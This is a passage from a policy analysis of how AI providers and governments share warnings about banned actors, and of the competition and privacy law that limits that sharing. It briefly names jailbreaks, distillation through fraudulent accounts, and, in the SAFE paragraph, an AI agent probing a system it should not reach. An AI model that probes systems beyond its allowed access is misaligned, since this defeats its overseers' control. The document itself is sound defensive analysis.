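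In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reported to be sharing information through the FMF to detect attempts to copy their models against their terms, identify who was responsible and stop them from succeeding. This account, in the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, came from unnamed people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment.

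This is the clearest public evidence of rival AI providers cooperating to identify actors. They have reason to cooperate because distillers spread their requests over large networks of accounts, and one company may see only part of a network that also targets the others. It is unclear from the reporting what data the companies exchange. They could be comparing account details, or only describing patterns of requests that suggest distillation. It is also not public whether any of them has banned an account as a result.

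The available reporting doesn't say whether the companies share information about distillation under the FMF's March 2025 agreement or under a separate arrangement. If they use the FMF agreement, they must be reading "unauthorized access" fairly broadly, because a distiller's accounts can work just like those of paying customers and are often illicit because they break the provider's terms. The same reading could cover an organised scam that uses fake accounts.

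AI developers have an unusually strong commercial interest in warning one another about unauthorised distillation. US officials estimated that it costs Silicon Valley's AI developers billions of dollars in profit each year, according to one person who described the findings to reporters. The victims of a romance scam bear most of the losses, so a provider has less to gain financially from warning its competitors about one.

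There is also a safety argument. Meserole told Congress that distillation can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. If the company that made the copy then releases it openly, criminals and hostile states can use those capabilities without restriction. The strength of this argument depends partly on how much distillation contributes to rival models. As of April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not published evidence of how much Chinese developers' progress relied on distillation.

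Even with these incentives, sharing remained limited. The people familiar with it blamed uncertainty about what competition law allows. If the companies limit sharing when their own profits are at stake, they may be at least as cautious about sharing information on misuse that has little effect on those profits.

### Direct exchanges between companies

Two companies can also share information directly about any kind of misuse, as long as both are willing and the law allows it. Microsoft promised in 2024 to warn other providers this way, but it has not published a count of its warnings.

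One of the few examples that name both companies involves scam centres. OpenAI wrote in its October 2025 report that it and Meta had each shared information on threat actors, which contributed to further investigation and enforcement. It argued that sharing mattered because large scam centres often try to restart after a disruption and change some of their habits to avoid being caught again.

A case from the same report shows why each company's information complements the other's. Scammers, probably in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write text messages inviting Americans to join WhatsApp groups about investing. One message happened to reach an OpenAI investigator. In the groups, about half a dozen accounts discussed their trades, with one posing as an expert and the rest as investors of varying confidence. The scammers had written the whole conversation themselves and used ChatGPT to translate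 it from Chinese in a single block.

OpenAI could see the entire script in one request, while WhatsApp, which Meta owns, could see the accounts that delivered it. After WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers used ChatGPT to write messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported them. OpenAI did not say whether its information had led to this ban.

Meta develops AI models and belongs to the FMF, but this exchange seems to have concerned its messaging and social media services. Removing an operation's accounts from the places where it finds victims helps, but the exchange doesn't show that another AI provider would have recognised the scammers if they had used its model for their translations instead.

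OpenAI shared indicators after all three hacking cases in the October 2025 report. It described the recipients as "industry partners" in the cases of a Russian-speaking malware developer and a Chinese-speaking phishing group, and as "partners" in the case of the Korean-language accounts. These could be other AI developers, security companies or email providers. The Chinese-speaking group had also used ChatGPT to research how to automate more of its work with DeepSeek, though OpenAI could not confirm whether the group had done so. DeepSeek would have been an obvious company to warn, but nothing public indicates that OpenAI warned it.

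Anthropic was more specific in the case of the Chinese studio behind the fake dating apps. It told the developers of the other models involved what it had found. This kind of notice is the most likely to affect an actor's use of several developers' models at once, because it reaches companies whose models the actor is already using. Anthropic did not report what the other developers did with the information.

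### What security companies add

Security companies find attackers' malware on victims' machines and collect their phishing emails, but usually can't see what the same attackers typed into a chatbot. AI providers can see those chats, but usually can't see how the attackers use the output.

OpenAI combined both kinds of evidence in the Chinese phishing case. The security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had published research on hackers whose activity overlapped with that of the banned accounts. Proofpoint called its group UNK_DROPPITCH, and Volexity called its group UTA0388. Besides the matching email address, OpenAI noticed that some of the accounts' programming work resembled a piece of malware that Volexity had named GOVERSHELL and Proofpoint had named HealthKick. After banning the accounts, OpenAI shared indicators with its partners.

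In this case, public research from security companies helped a provider understand who it was dealing with, and the provider then privately shared information in return. Because each company invents its own names for actors, a recipient needs details such as addresses and code to tell whether two reports describe the same actor.

The overlap between the Korean-language accounts and the campaign Trellix had described was useful for judging who might be behind the accounts, but it did not show what those people had gained from ChatGPT. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware used in the campaign.

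Public threat reports from other AI developers can work in much the same way. For example, OpenAI used a report from Anthropic to link an influence operation to an actor it had already banned. Anyone can read these reports, including providers outside the FMF, but they come out late. Readers of Anthropic's September 2026 report may have waited about nine months to learn of some cases.

### Channels that run through governments

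According to Meserole, many frontier developers have voluntary arrangements with the US government, including with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) has published a playbook for companies that want to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities to it. The playbook covers the protections that apply to shared information and what the agency does after receiving it.

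A government agency could collect a warning from one developer and pass it to the rest. It could also add intelligence that no company has, though much of that intelligence is secret. Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that knowledge of how hostile actors seek dangerous AI capabilities will stay classified, and she calls for a threat fusion centre where government and developers could work on it together.

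Hersman also describes poor cooperation between the two sides in June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of a jailbreak. Anthropic disputed the decision because it considered the jailbreak narrow, and it restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. In Hersman's view, the two sides had to improvise because they lacked standard procedures and a shared set of facts. Developers who saw the government's response may hesitate to volunteer information about the next jailbreak.

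Several newer schemes deal with problems other than banned users. In July 2026, the White House set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI developers, security companies and operators of essential services will use it to coordinate their defences. The White House declined to name the companies taking part. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that Gold Eagle collects reports of software flaws found by AI models, checks them, removes duplicates and helps to distribute fixes. These fixes can protect a company from a banned hacker, but the clearinghouse is not meant to identify the hacker to providers.

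More than 120 technology organisations proposed another exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, members would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses, such as an AI agent probing a system it should not have been able to reach. The draft focuses on learning from such failures and does not address enforcement.

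The government channel for sharing information about fraud is more promising. In November 2026, the Trump administration announced a Threat Disruption Center to act against foreign networks behind cybercrime, scams and sextortion, in which criminals threaten to release sexual images. *Trump administration announces threat disruption center to combat cybercrime* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that companies and investigators will share intelligence there and use it to shut down web domains, ban social media accounts and pause victims' payments.

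The organisers noted that these criminals increasingly use AI. They listed social media, web hosting, banking, payments and cryptocurrency as services useful for stopping the criminals, but did not mention AI providers. If AI providers joined, the centre could cover many of the scams that probably fall outside the FMF agreement. It might also combine a provider's information with a bank's, which could show whether a scam kept taking money after the provider banned its accounts.

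### The proposed AI information-sharing centre

In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Similar centres already exist for industries such as water, finance and health care. Companies send them warnings and technical details about attacks, and the centres pass these on to their other members. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan assigned the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director to set up the AI centre.

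The proposed centre could help address the complaint about GTG-1002 discussed earlier, that organisations did not receive enough indicators to check their networks. A developer could send addresses and domains to the centre, and power companies or hospitals could search their networks for them. The centre might also help one AI provider recognise customers that another has banned, but this depends on details the government has not published, such as whether members could exchange account information.

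Progress on the AI information-sharing center has been slow. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a "pre-decisional memo" was still moving through government and that he knew of no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that officials were also trying to avoid duplicating what private companies already had. In April, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, urged the administration to speed up the work (FDD, 2026).

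By then, people disagreed about whether AI needed its own centre. The IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing centres, and Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. The IT-ISAC and the FMF have an interest in giving this advice, since they already run channels that a new centre might duplicate or compete with. The advice is still reasonable, because companies would need time to trust a new centre with sensitive details. But the existing industry centres were not designed for AI developers, and the FMF restricts its sharing to six companies. Relying on these channels alone would leave gaps unless they admitted more members or covered more kinds of misuse.

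The government's attention later shifted to a White House AI task force. On 2 November, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA had been missing from public discussions of the group, and that experts thought this could hinder its work with operators of essential services. The agency's absence was also a poor sign for the AI-ISAC, whose development Andersen had described earlier in the year. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, the task force discussed national standards on 12 November for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information.

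As of December 2026, there was no public sign that the AI-ISAC had opened, and no launch date. Some companies may have discussed its design with officials, but no provider could use it to warn another about a banned actor.

### How the channels compare

Delivery times for the private channels are not public, so the table can only indicate how fast each could work. It relies on the public record, so the actual exchanges may be more detailed than it shows.

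| Channel | Speed | Detail | Who can take part | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMF agreement | Ongoing; no times published | Jailbreaks and other vulnerabilities confirmed; account identifiers unknown | Six member companies | Mainly CBRN and advanced cyber risks; fraud and propaganda doubtful |
| Distillation sharing through the FMF | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, by press accounts | Unauthorised copying of models |
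| Direct exchange | Potentially within hours; no times published | Technical indicators in some cases, findings about actors in others | Any two willing companies | Any, within legal limits |
| Security companies' public research | After the research is finished | Often malware, domains and addresses; little on use of models | Everyone | Mostly hacking |
| Developers' threat reports | Up to about nine months after a ban | Varies greatly by case | Everyone | Whatever the developer chooses to publish |
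| US government contacts | Unknown | Mostly incidents and vulnerabilities; some intelligence is secret | Participating companies and agencies | Mainly security risks |
| Threat Disruption Center | New in November 2026; intended to be fast | Intelligence that supports takedowns | Law enforcement and companies, with AI developers not mentioned | Cybercrime, scams and sextortion |
| AI-ISAC | Not operating | Undecided | Undecided | AI-related security threats |

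Direct exchange has the best combination of speed, detail and range, but it depends on someone knowing whom to contact and deciding to do so. An investigator who sees that an actor uses Gemini can warn Google. If the actor moves to another model after the ban, the investigator may never learn which developer to warn.

A standing group like the FMF can solve that problem by sending one warning to all its members before anyone knows where the actor will turn up next. The FMF's summaries allow this for some hackers and for people seeking dangerous weapons, but probably not for a scam centre. In that case, OpenAI would have to write to each provider separately, or publish a report and hope that the others could use it.

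Chinese companies are also outside the FMF, so its information sharing doesn't reach them. If a group banned from ChatGPT switches to a model hosted by one of these companies, OpenAI could still write to the company directly, even though it may be one that American developers accuse of distillation. No developer has publicly described contacting a Chinese company this way.

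## What do competition law, privacy law and fairness to users allow providers to share?

Competition law limits what rival providers may do together, and privacy law limits what each may reveal about its customers. A US statute, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, relaxes both limits, but only for threats to computer systems. A provider therefore has much more legal protection when it warns a competitor about a hacker than about a romance scammer.

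### Warning a rival and agreeing with one

An American company can usually turn a customer away for its own reasons, as long as it decides alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, so competitors who agree to refuse someone's business risk a group boycott claim. Courts condemn some boycotts automatically and judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to automatically condemn a buying cooperative for expelling a member, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something essential to competing. A few companies that together control the most capable AI models would find it harder to avoid automatic condemnation than the cooperative did.

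A good motive does not fully protect competitors who jointly refuse to deal with someone. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress manufacturers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held the boycott unlawful and said it would have been unlawful even if the copying broke the law. AI developers who jointly refused to serve companies that distil their models would be in a similar position. They could argue that distillers, unlike the dress shops, use false identities and create security risks, but they would still be competitors acting together against companies that copy them.

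The Court was more lenient about exchanging information in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925). Cement manufacturers had shared lists of customers behind on their payments, and details of building contracts that helped them catch buyers ordering cement under false pretences. The Court found this lawful because the manufacturers had not agreed on how to treat anyone on the lists, and each used its own judgement.

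By the same reasoning, Anthropic could send OpenAI a banned fraudster's email address and the reason for the ban, and OpenAI could check its own records and decide what to do. A promise among companies to ban anyone whom one of them bans would be far riskier. Using software that closes an account as soon as a competitor's list names its owner carries a risk somewhere in between. Even if the companies have promised each other nothing, a court could infer an agreement if they all act on every entry without looking at the evidence.

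This may be why the Frontier Model Forum's agreement doesn't list closing accounts among its permitted uses, though the Forum hasn't explained the omission. It has said only that it built legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

European law draws a similar line. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice considered a register through which Spanish lenders shared information on borrowers' debts. It found such registers acceptable in principle if the market was not highly concentrated, the lenders could not identify one another through the register, and all lenders had access on fair terms. An exchange among six AI developers might not meet the first condition, and a warning that names the provider behind a ban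 would not meet the second.

### The 2014 guidance on cyber threats

In April 2014, the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission, which enforce competition law, tried to reassure companies that were nervous about sharing information on hackers. In their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, they concluded that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise competition concerns. They would consider what information companies were exchanging and why, and whether the exchange was likely to raise prices or reduce output, quality, service or innovation.

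The statement covers technical material such as file fingerprints, malicious web addresses, characteristics of malware and the email addresses that attacks come from. The agencies contrasted this with prices, costs and business plans, which competitors could use to collude. They relied partly on a 2000 letter in which the Justice Department approved an Electric Power Research Institute plan for energy companies to share security practices, vulnerabilities and possibly live information about attacks. Participants were not to discuss equipment prices or recommend particular vendors.

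Two of the footnotes are more relevant to banned users. One says that FTC staff approved an information exchange among money transmitters in 2013 and thought it might help protect consumers. The other cites a 1998 letter about the Year 2000 computer bug, in which the Justice Department warned that it would be concerned if companies used their joint programme to agree not to deal with certain suppliers. An agreement to reject certain customers would raise much the same problem.

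The guidance describes how two agencies intend to enforce the law. It doesn't stop a banned customer from suing, and a private plaintiff who wins can recover three times their losses. It also doesn't address ordinary scams, propaganda or dangerous biological research.

The statement draws heavily on guidelines for collaboration among competitors that the agencies issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024. The Justice Department acknowledged in February 2026 that the withdrawal had left businesses without guidance. The department and the FTC asked for public comments by 24 April on possible replacements, including on information sharing and conditional dealing with competitors. The Sherman Act and the court decisions hadn't changed, but companies could no longer rely on the agencies' explanation of how they applied the law to collaborations.

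AI developers felt this uncertainty most clearly over distillation. People familiar with their exchanges told reporters that the companies needed more clarity from the government, according to the Hindustan Times. Meserole asked Congress for guidance on what companies may share under competition and export control law, and said it would be especially valuable for distillation. Developers have both safety and commercial reasons to share information about distillers, whereas the 2014 statement assumes that companies share cyber threat information almost entirely to protect networks.

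Before starting a specific scheme, a group of developers could describe it to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, as the Electric Power Research Institute did. The department would then tell them whether it intended to challenge the scheme.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act gives firmer protection than the guidance because it is a statute. It covers the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", which the U.S. Code (2024) defines as information necessary to describe or identify certain features of an attack. These include malicious probing of a system, a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, the remote control of compromised machines, and the harm an incident has caused. The definition also includes any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat if no other law prohibits disclosing it.

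A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. A company can share indicators of threats to systems it does not own. If a hacker uses Claude to write malware for an attack on a hospital, Anthropic can share the address of the server that controls the malware, even though the hacker did not attack Claude.

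The U.S. Code's sharing provisions allow one company to give such an indicator to another for a cybersecurity purpose "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The exchange does not violate competition law, and the Code's liability provisions require courts to dismiss lawsuits over sharing or receiving indicators if it was done as the Act requires. The Act also overrides state laws that restrict the activities it authorises.

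Companies must secure the indicators against unauthorised access, respect lawful restrictions the sender places on their use, and remove personal information they know is not directly related to the threat. Federal guidance from 2016 gives the example of a phishing email, where the sender's address can be directly related to the threat but the recipients' names and addresses generally are not.

The Act's protection against competition claims does not cover a common ban list, because the Act does not permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists. A provider takes much less legal risk by sending competitors the address a hacker used in an attack than by sending them a list of everyone it has banned. The Act also leaves existing contracts in place, so a provider still has to consider what it promised customers in its terms of service.

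The table applies these definitions to information a provider might want to share. No court has decided these questions for AI models, so the answers are interpretations of the text.

| Information | Does the Act cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Address of a server that controls malware | Yes | It identifies the remote control of compromised machines |
| Email address that someone used both for phishing and for a ChatGPT account | Probably | It helps identify an attack on other people's accounts |
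| Jailbreak that makes a model explain how to produce a toxin | Doubtful | The definition of a security control concerns protecting systems and data, not people who might be poisoned |
| Payment card of a romance scammer | No, unless he also breaks into accounts or systems | Deceiving a victim does not by itself harm a computer system |
| Accounts that write covert propaganda | No, unless the operators also hack | Misleading readers is not an attack on a system, and the Act excludes speech protected by the First Amendment |
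| Accounts in a distillation network | Arguable | Developers could claim harm to confidentiality, but the Act excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service |

The Act therefore covers only part of what the FMF agreement covers. Both apply to hacking, but the FMF also treats help with biological and chemical weapons as a central concern, and someone who asks a model for such help may never threaten a computer system. Members who share information about that person would have to rely on ordinary competition and privacy law.

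### Whether the Act is in force

The Act was in force at the start of December 2026, but only until the 11th. Congress originally enacted it for ten years and let it expire on 30 September 2025. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) listed what companies lost that day, including protection from lawsuits and competition claims, and limits on how regulators could use shared information. Companies could still share information, but they again had to justify it under other laws. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* had warned that private exchanges might collapse without the Act's explicit authorisations.

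Congress revived the Act on 12 November 2025, but only until 30 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), which advised companies to prepare for another lapse. A later spending law extended the Act to 30 September 2026 and made the renewal retroactive to the original expiry, as the lawyer Jacqueline Brown explained. Congress then passed another stopgap that would move the expiry to 11 December, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

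A longer renewal of the Act has support but has become tied to unrelated disputes. The House passed a version of the annual defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked Congress to keep this provision. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, insisted that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Senators were also divided over the defence bill because of the war with Iran. Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026) reports that Senate leader John Thune said on 3 December that negotiations on a combined package were continuing.

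Repeated short extensions make it harder for AI developers to build a permanent channel for sharing warnings, because they can't be sure that a warning sent next month will have the same protection as one sent today. Few lawyers would recommend relying on another retroactive renewal.

### US privacy law and the contents of chats

Where the 2015 Act does not apply, providers have to consider the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Braverman (2014) pointed out in *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* that the competition guidance did not reduce liability under privacy laws.

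Under the 1986 Act, a company it covers may generally give customer records, such as names, email addresses, payment details, network addresses and login times, to another private company. It may not knowingly disclose the contents of communications to anyone unless an exception applies. Contents include any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a message.

This Act would therefore allow OpenAI to tell Google which email address and payment card a scammer used. Sending Google the scammer's chats would be harder to justify. Even a summary might be a problem, because "this customer asked for messages to persuade lonely people to invest" also reveals the meaning of what the customer wrote. This makes investigators' work harder, since the chats often contain the best evidence of misuse.

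Several exceptions may help. A provider can disclose contents with the user's lawful consent, which it might try to obtain in its terms of service. It can also disclose them when doing so is necessarily incident to protecting its own rights or property. That exception suits a provider pursuing people who steal its service better than one trying to protect a scam victim on another platform. A provider can also disclose contents to a government body when it believes in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious injury, but this exception does not cover warning a competitor.

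Courts haven't settled how far the Act applies to chatbots. Congress wrote it for companies that carry messages between people or store and process data for customers. A chatbot provider does some of this, but it also answers the messages itself. If a court treated the provider as the intended recipient of a user's messages, the provider could consent to their disclosure. If a provider has permission to use customers' data for more than storage and processing, such as training models, part of the Act may not apply to it. Until courts decide, a cautious provider will treat chats as protected contents.

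The rules for sharing records are stricter when the recipient is a government. A provider may give a scammer's payment details to a rival, but it needs legal process or an exception to give them to a US agency. This could limit what AI providers contribute to the new Threat Disruption Center if they join it, because its members include law enforcement and the 2015 Act does not cover most scams. Providers also have to keep the promises in their privacy policies, because the FTC can treat a broken promise to consumers as a deceptive practice.

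### European data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to all personal data, so sharing an email address can need as much justification as sharing a chat. It covers providers established in the EU and those elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU. It does not protect companies as such, so it may not cover a spyware firm's domain, but it does cover the name of the firm's employee.

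A provider needs a legal basis for sharing personal data. The most suitable is usually legitimate interest, which applies when the provider or the recipient has a lawful interest, the sharing is necessary for that interest, and the rights and interests of the person concerned do not outweigh it. The GDPR's explanatory recitals recognise preventing fraud and protecting network security as legitimate interests, as long as the use of data is strictly necessary.

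Privacy law's necessity requirement limits how much providers can share. To check whether a fraudster has an account, OpenAI might need an email address and a payment identifier from Anthropic, but not his complete chat history. Anthropic could first send a scrambled form of the address and disclose more only if OpenAI finds a match. Scrambling reduces the exposure of people whose addresses don't match, but regulators generally still treat scrambled addresses as personal data if someone can link them back to an individual.

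Article 10 adds a stricter rule for data about criminal convictions and offences. A private company can use such data only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. National rules differ on how this applies to suspicions that no court has tested. In the Netherlands, companies that want to share a blacklist containing criminal data generally need a licence from the data protection authority. It won't help a provider much to say that someone broke its terms, instead of calling him a criminal, if the entry describes a fraud.

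Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. One exception covers decisions that are necessary for a contract, but the company must then let the person obtain human review and contest the outcome. Losing a chatbot used for recipes probably isn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but a developer whose business depends on access to a model has a better argument.

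The Court of Justice broadened this rule in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A German credit agency had calculated scores automatically and supplied them to lenders. The court held that producing a score could itself be an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily. A provider that automatically labels someone a threat may therefore share responsibility when another company closes that person's account because of the label.

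People also have the right to see data about themselves, correct it and object to its use. If a provider corrects or erases an entry, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to tell each recipient unless this is impossible or involves disproportionate effort. A recipient normally has to tell the person that it obtained the data, usually within a month, but it can withhold the notice if giving it would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including to its rule on automated decisions.

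### No general duty to warn another provider

The EU and California both require some AI developers to report serious incidents to authorities. But neither the EU's code of practice nor California's SB 53 requires a provider to notify another provider when it bans someone.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The voluntary code of practice, which helps companies show that they comply, gives them two days to make an initial report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for some other serious harms. A ban for breaking a provider's rules is not in itself a reportable incident.

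SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which generally means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Most of the published hacking and fraud cases would fall well below that threshold. From 2027, the office is to publish yearly summaries, but these will be anonymous and combined, so other developers couldn't use them to recognise a banned customer.

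The 2015 Act doesn't fill this gap, because it creates no duty to share an indicator, warn anyone or act on a warning. A provider can therefore ban a dangerous actor without telling any other company and still comply with all these rules.

### The case against a shared ban list

A common list could save other providers from having to detect the same actor separately, but it could also spread one company's mistakes to all of them. If Anthropic had automatically passed every ban to its competitors in the second half of 2025, many of the customers affected by the 1,700 bans it overturned could have lost access elsewhere before it reversed them. The number of reversals doesn't measure how many bans were wrong, because some people with good grounds never appeal and a company may restore an account for reasons other than a mistake.

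Some errors are predictable, because stolen API keys and shared resellers can make an innocent customer look guilty. Even a list with very few errors could produce many false matches when a provider checks it against millions of honest users. Each additional provider that acts on a mistaken entry increases the harm to the person listed. It may also make the entry look better supported than it is, because a ban copied from another company adds no new evidence.

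Providers also ban people for different reasons. Other providers may accept some of the users Anthropic bans for breaking its regional restrictions. Another company might consider the banned venom researcher's work dangerous, legitimate or in need of closer supervision. An entry with only a name and the word "banned" would hide these differences.

Mastercard runs a list of this kind, called MATCH, which records merchants whose card-processing contracts a bank has terminated for reasons such as fraud or excessive disputed payments. Other banks check it before they accept a merchant, and an entry normally stays for five years. Mastercard leaves the decision to each bank, but a listed merchant can still find it very hard to get card processing. The merchant usually has to persuade the bank that made the entry to correct it, and that bank has no commercial reason to hurry for a former customer.

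AI companies that share a list of banned users could also be competitors of the users on it. Suppose a start-up uses Claude to build a programming assistant, and Anthropic suspects it of collecting outputs to train its own model. If Anthropic's accusation led OpenAI and Google to cut it off too, three companies that sell programming assistants would have removed a rival. The accusation might be true, but the start-up would have reason to want a third party to examine it.

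The opposing argument is that explanations can tip off dangerous actors and appeals can keep them online for longer. How much harm this does varies widely with the type of misuse. A delay of a few hours can matter a great deal when a hacker is inside a hospital's network, but it seldom matters when a company is deciding whether to renew the account of someone who once wrote fake reviews.

### Safeguards for people on the list

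Providers could reduce these risks by attaching evidence to each entry. A recipient would need to know which rule the user broke, how confident the first provider was, and whether an identifier belonged to the user or was only connected to the activity, as a victim's stolen card would be. Evidence would be easiest to share for hacking, where a malware sample or server address can support the accusation and the 2015 Act may protect its disclosure. For scams, the evidence is often in chats that privacy law makes difficult to share. If the first provider withheld the chats, the recipient would have less to check, so it should treat the warning as a reason to look at its own records.

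Entries also need expiry dates, which should depend on the kind of data. An internet address may pass to another customer within days, while a payment identifier can remain useful for much longer. The provider that made an entry could renew it if new evidence appeared. Automatic expiry would help people who never ask to be removed because they don't know they are on a list.

If each recipient reviews a case independently, it can apply its own rules, and the competing providers have a stronger claim that they have not agreed to a boycott. Meaningful human review also makes it less likely that the decision is solely automated under the GDPR, but an employee who approves every match in a few seconds adds little protection for the user. Providers could keep the number of reviews manageable by sharing only serious cases and looking for additional evidence before they close an account.

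Cifas, a British fraud-prevention organisation, combines several of these safeguards. Its members can record suspected fraud only if they have reasonable grounds and clear, relevant and rigorous evidence. The resulting marker can last up to six years, and members are not supposed to reject someone solely because of it. A person can complain to the company that recorded the marker and then to Cifas, and can take many disputes with financial companies to an independent ombudsman. These rules do not prevent cautious companies from treating a marker as proof of fraud, and people with one often struggle to open a bank account.

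An AI scheme would need an appeals process that extends beyond the provider that made the mistake. That provider should correct the entry and notify everyone who received it, and each recipient should then reconsider any ban that relied on it. If revealing the evidence would help someone evade detection, an independent reviewer could examine it in confidence and tell the user only the broad reason for the decision. In an urgent case, a provider could suspend the account first and hear the appeal soon afterwards, which would limit both the harm a real attacker can do and the time an innocent customer is locked out.

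## Can a second provider recognise an actor that another has banned?

A second provider can sometimes recognise an actor that another has banned. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It was confident about who ran the accounts partly because, in some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. OpenAI likewise read Anthropic's public reporting and recognised the actor behind A2Z, an influence operation that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024.

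In both examples, the actor had used more than one company's models before anyone made the connection. No AI provider is publicly known to have turned an actor away at sign-up because of a warning from another. Recognising an actor at sign-up would be harder, because a new account has no history and the provider has little to compare except the details the customer has just entered.

### What each identifier is worth

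A good identifier should stay with the actor for a long time, be shared by few other people, and reveal little about its owner, in case the first provider was wrong about them. No common identifier does well on all three. The ratings below are rough because AI providers don't publish how long their indicators keep working.

| Identifier | How long it stays useful | Innocent people who share it | Sensitivity |
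|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Years if the actor uses it elsewhere, days if it is disposable | Very few, mostly owners of hijacked mailboxes | High, as it often contains a name |
| Phone number | Months or years | Few at any one time, but numbers pass to new owners | High |
| Payment details | Up to a few years for an ordinary card, much less for a virtual one | Few, but they include victims of card theft | Very high |
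| Network address | Hours to months | From one household to thousands of people on a mobile network | Moderate |
| Device fingerprint (a combination of settings such as browser version and screen size) | Weeks or months, until updates change it | From nobody to many owners of the same phone | Moderate to high, as it allows tracking |
| The actor's own domains and servers | Weeks or months | Few, unless the actor hijacked someone's website | Low |
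| Patterns in requests | Potentially years | Depends on how unusual the pattern is | High if it reveals what someone wrote |

Outsiders can find it hard to judge how many people share an identifier. Anthropic does not serve Russia, and Kommersant's *Нейросеть ввела паспортный контроль* (2026) reports that Russians often pay for Claude through intermediaries, so accounts with the same payment details may have nothing else in common.

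Domains and servers are the easiest identifiers to share, because they reveal little about anyone's private life and can connect an account directly to an attack. A hacker who asks a model to fix a fake login page may paste in the page's web address, which another provider can search for. But many actors have no such infrastructure. A scammer who works entirely through WhatsApp, for example, may never mention a domain.

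A user's habits can outlast all the other identifiers, but common habits distinguish very few people. Guru and colleagues found that 84.4% of the 832 banned accounts had used Claude to evade security defences. Highly targeted phishing was about as common among the riskiest actors as among the least risky. If Anthropic told OpenAI only that a banned hacker disguises malware and writes phishing emails, the description would fit a large share of the hackers OpenAI sees.

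Combinations of habits are more distinctive, but a provider may need to see several accounts to notice them. Many of the Korean-language accounts in OpenAI's October 2025 report were active in the same narrow periods, and each was used for one kind of job, such as converting Chrome extensions for Safari or setting up private networks on Windows servers. If only one of these operators had moved to Claude, Anthropic might have seen just a programmer converting browser extensions.

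Habits also change, sometimes because people discuss them publicly. After months of online talk about long dashes as a sign of AI writing, a scam network probably based in Cambodia asked ChatGPT to leave them out.

### The sign-up address that had sent phishing emails

The case of the Chinese-speaking phishing group in the same report shows how useful a single identifier can be. OpenAI found that the group had registered at least one ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Recipients of those messages could see the address, and OpenAI had it in its sign-up records, so the two could be matched without reading any chats. Any other provider that had the address could have searched its own records for it.

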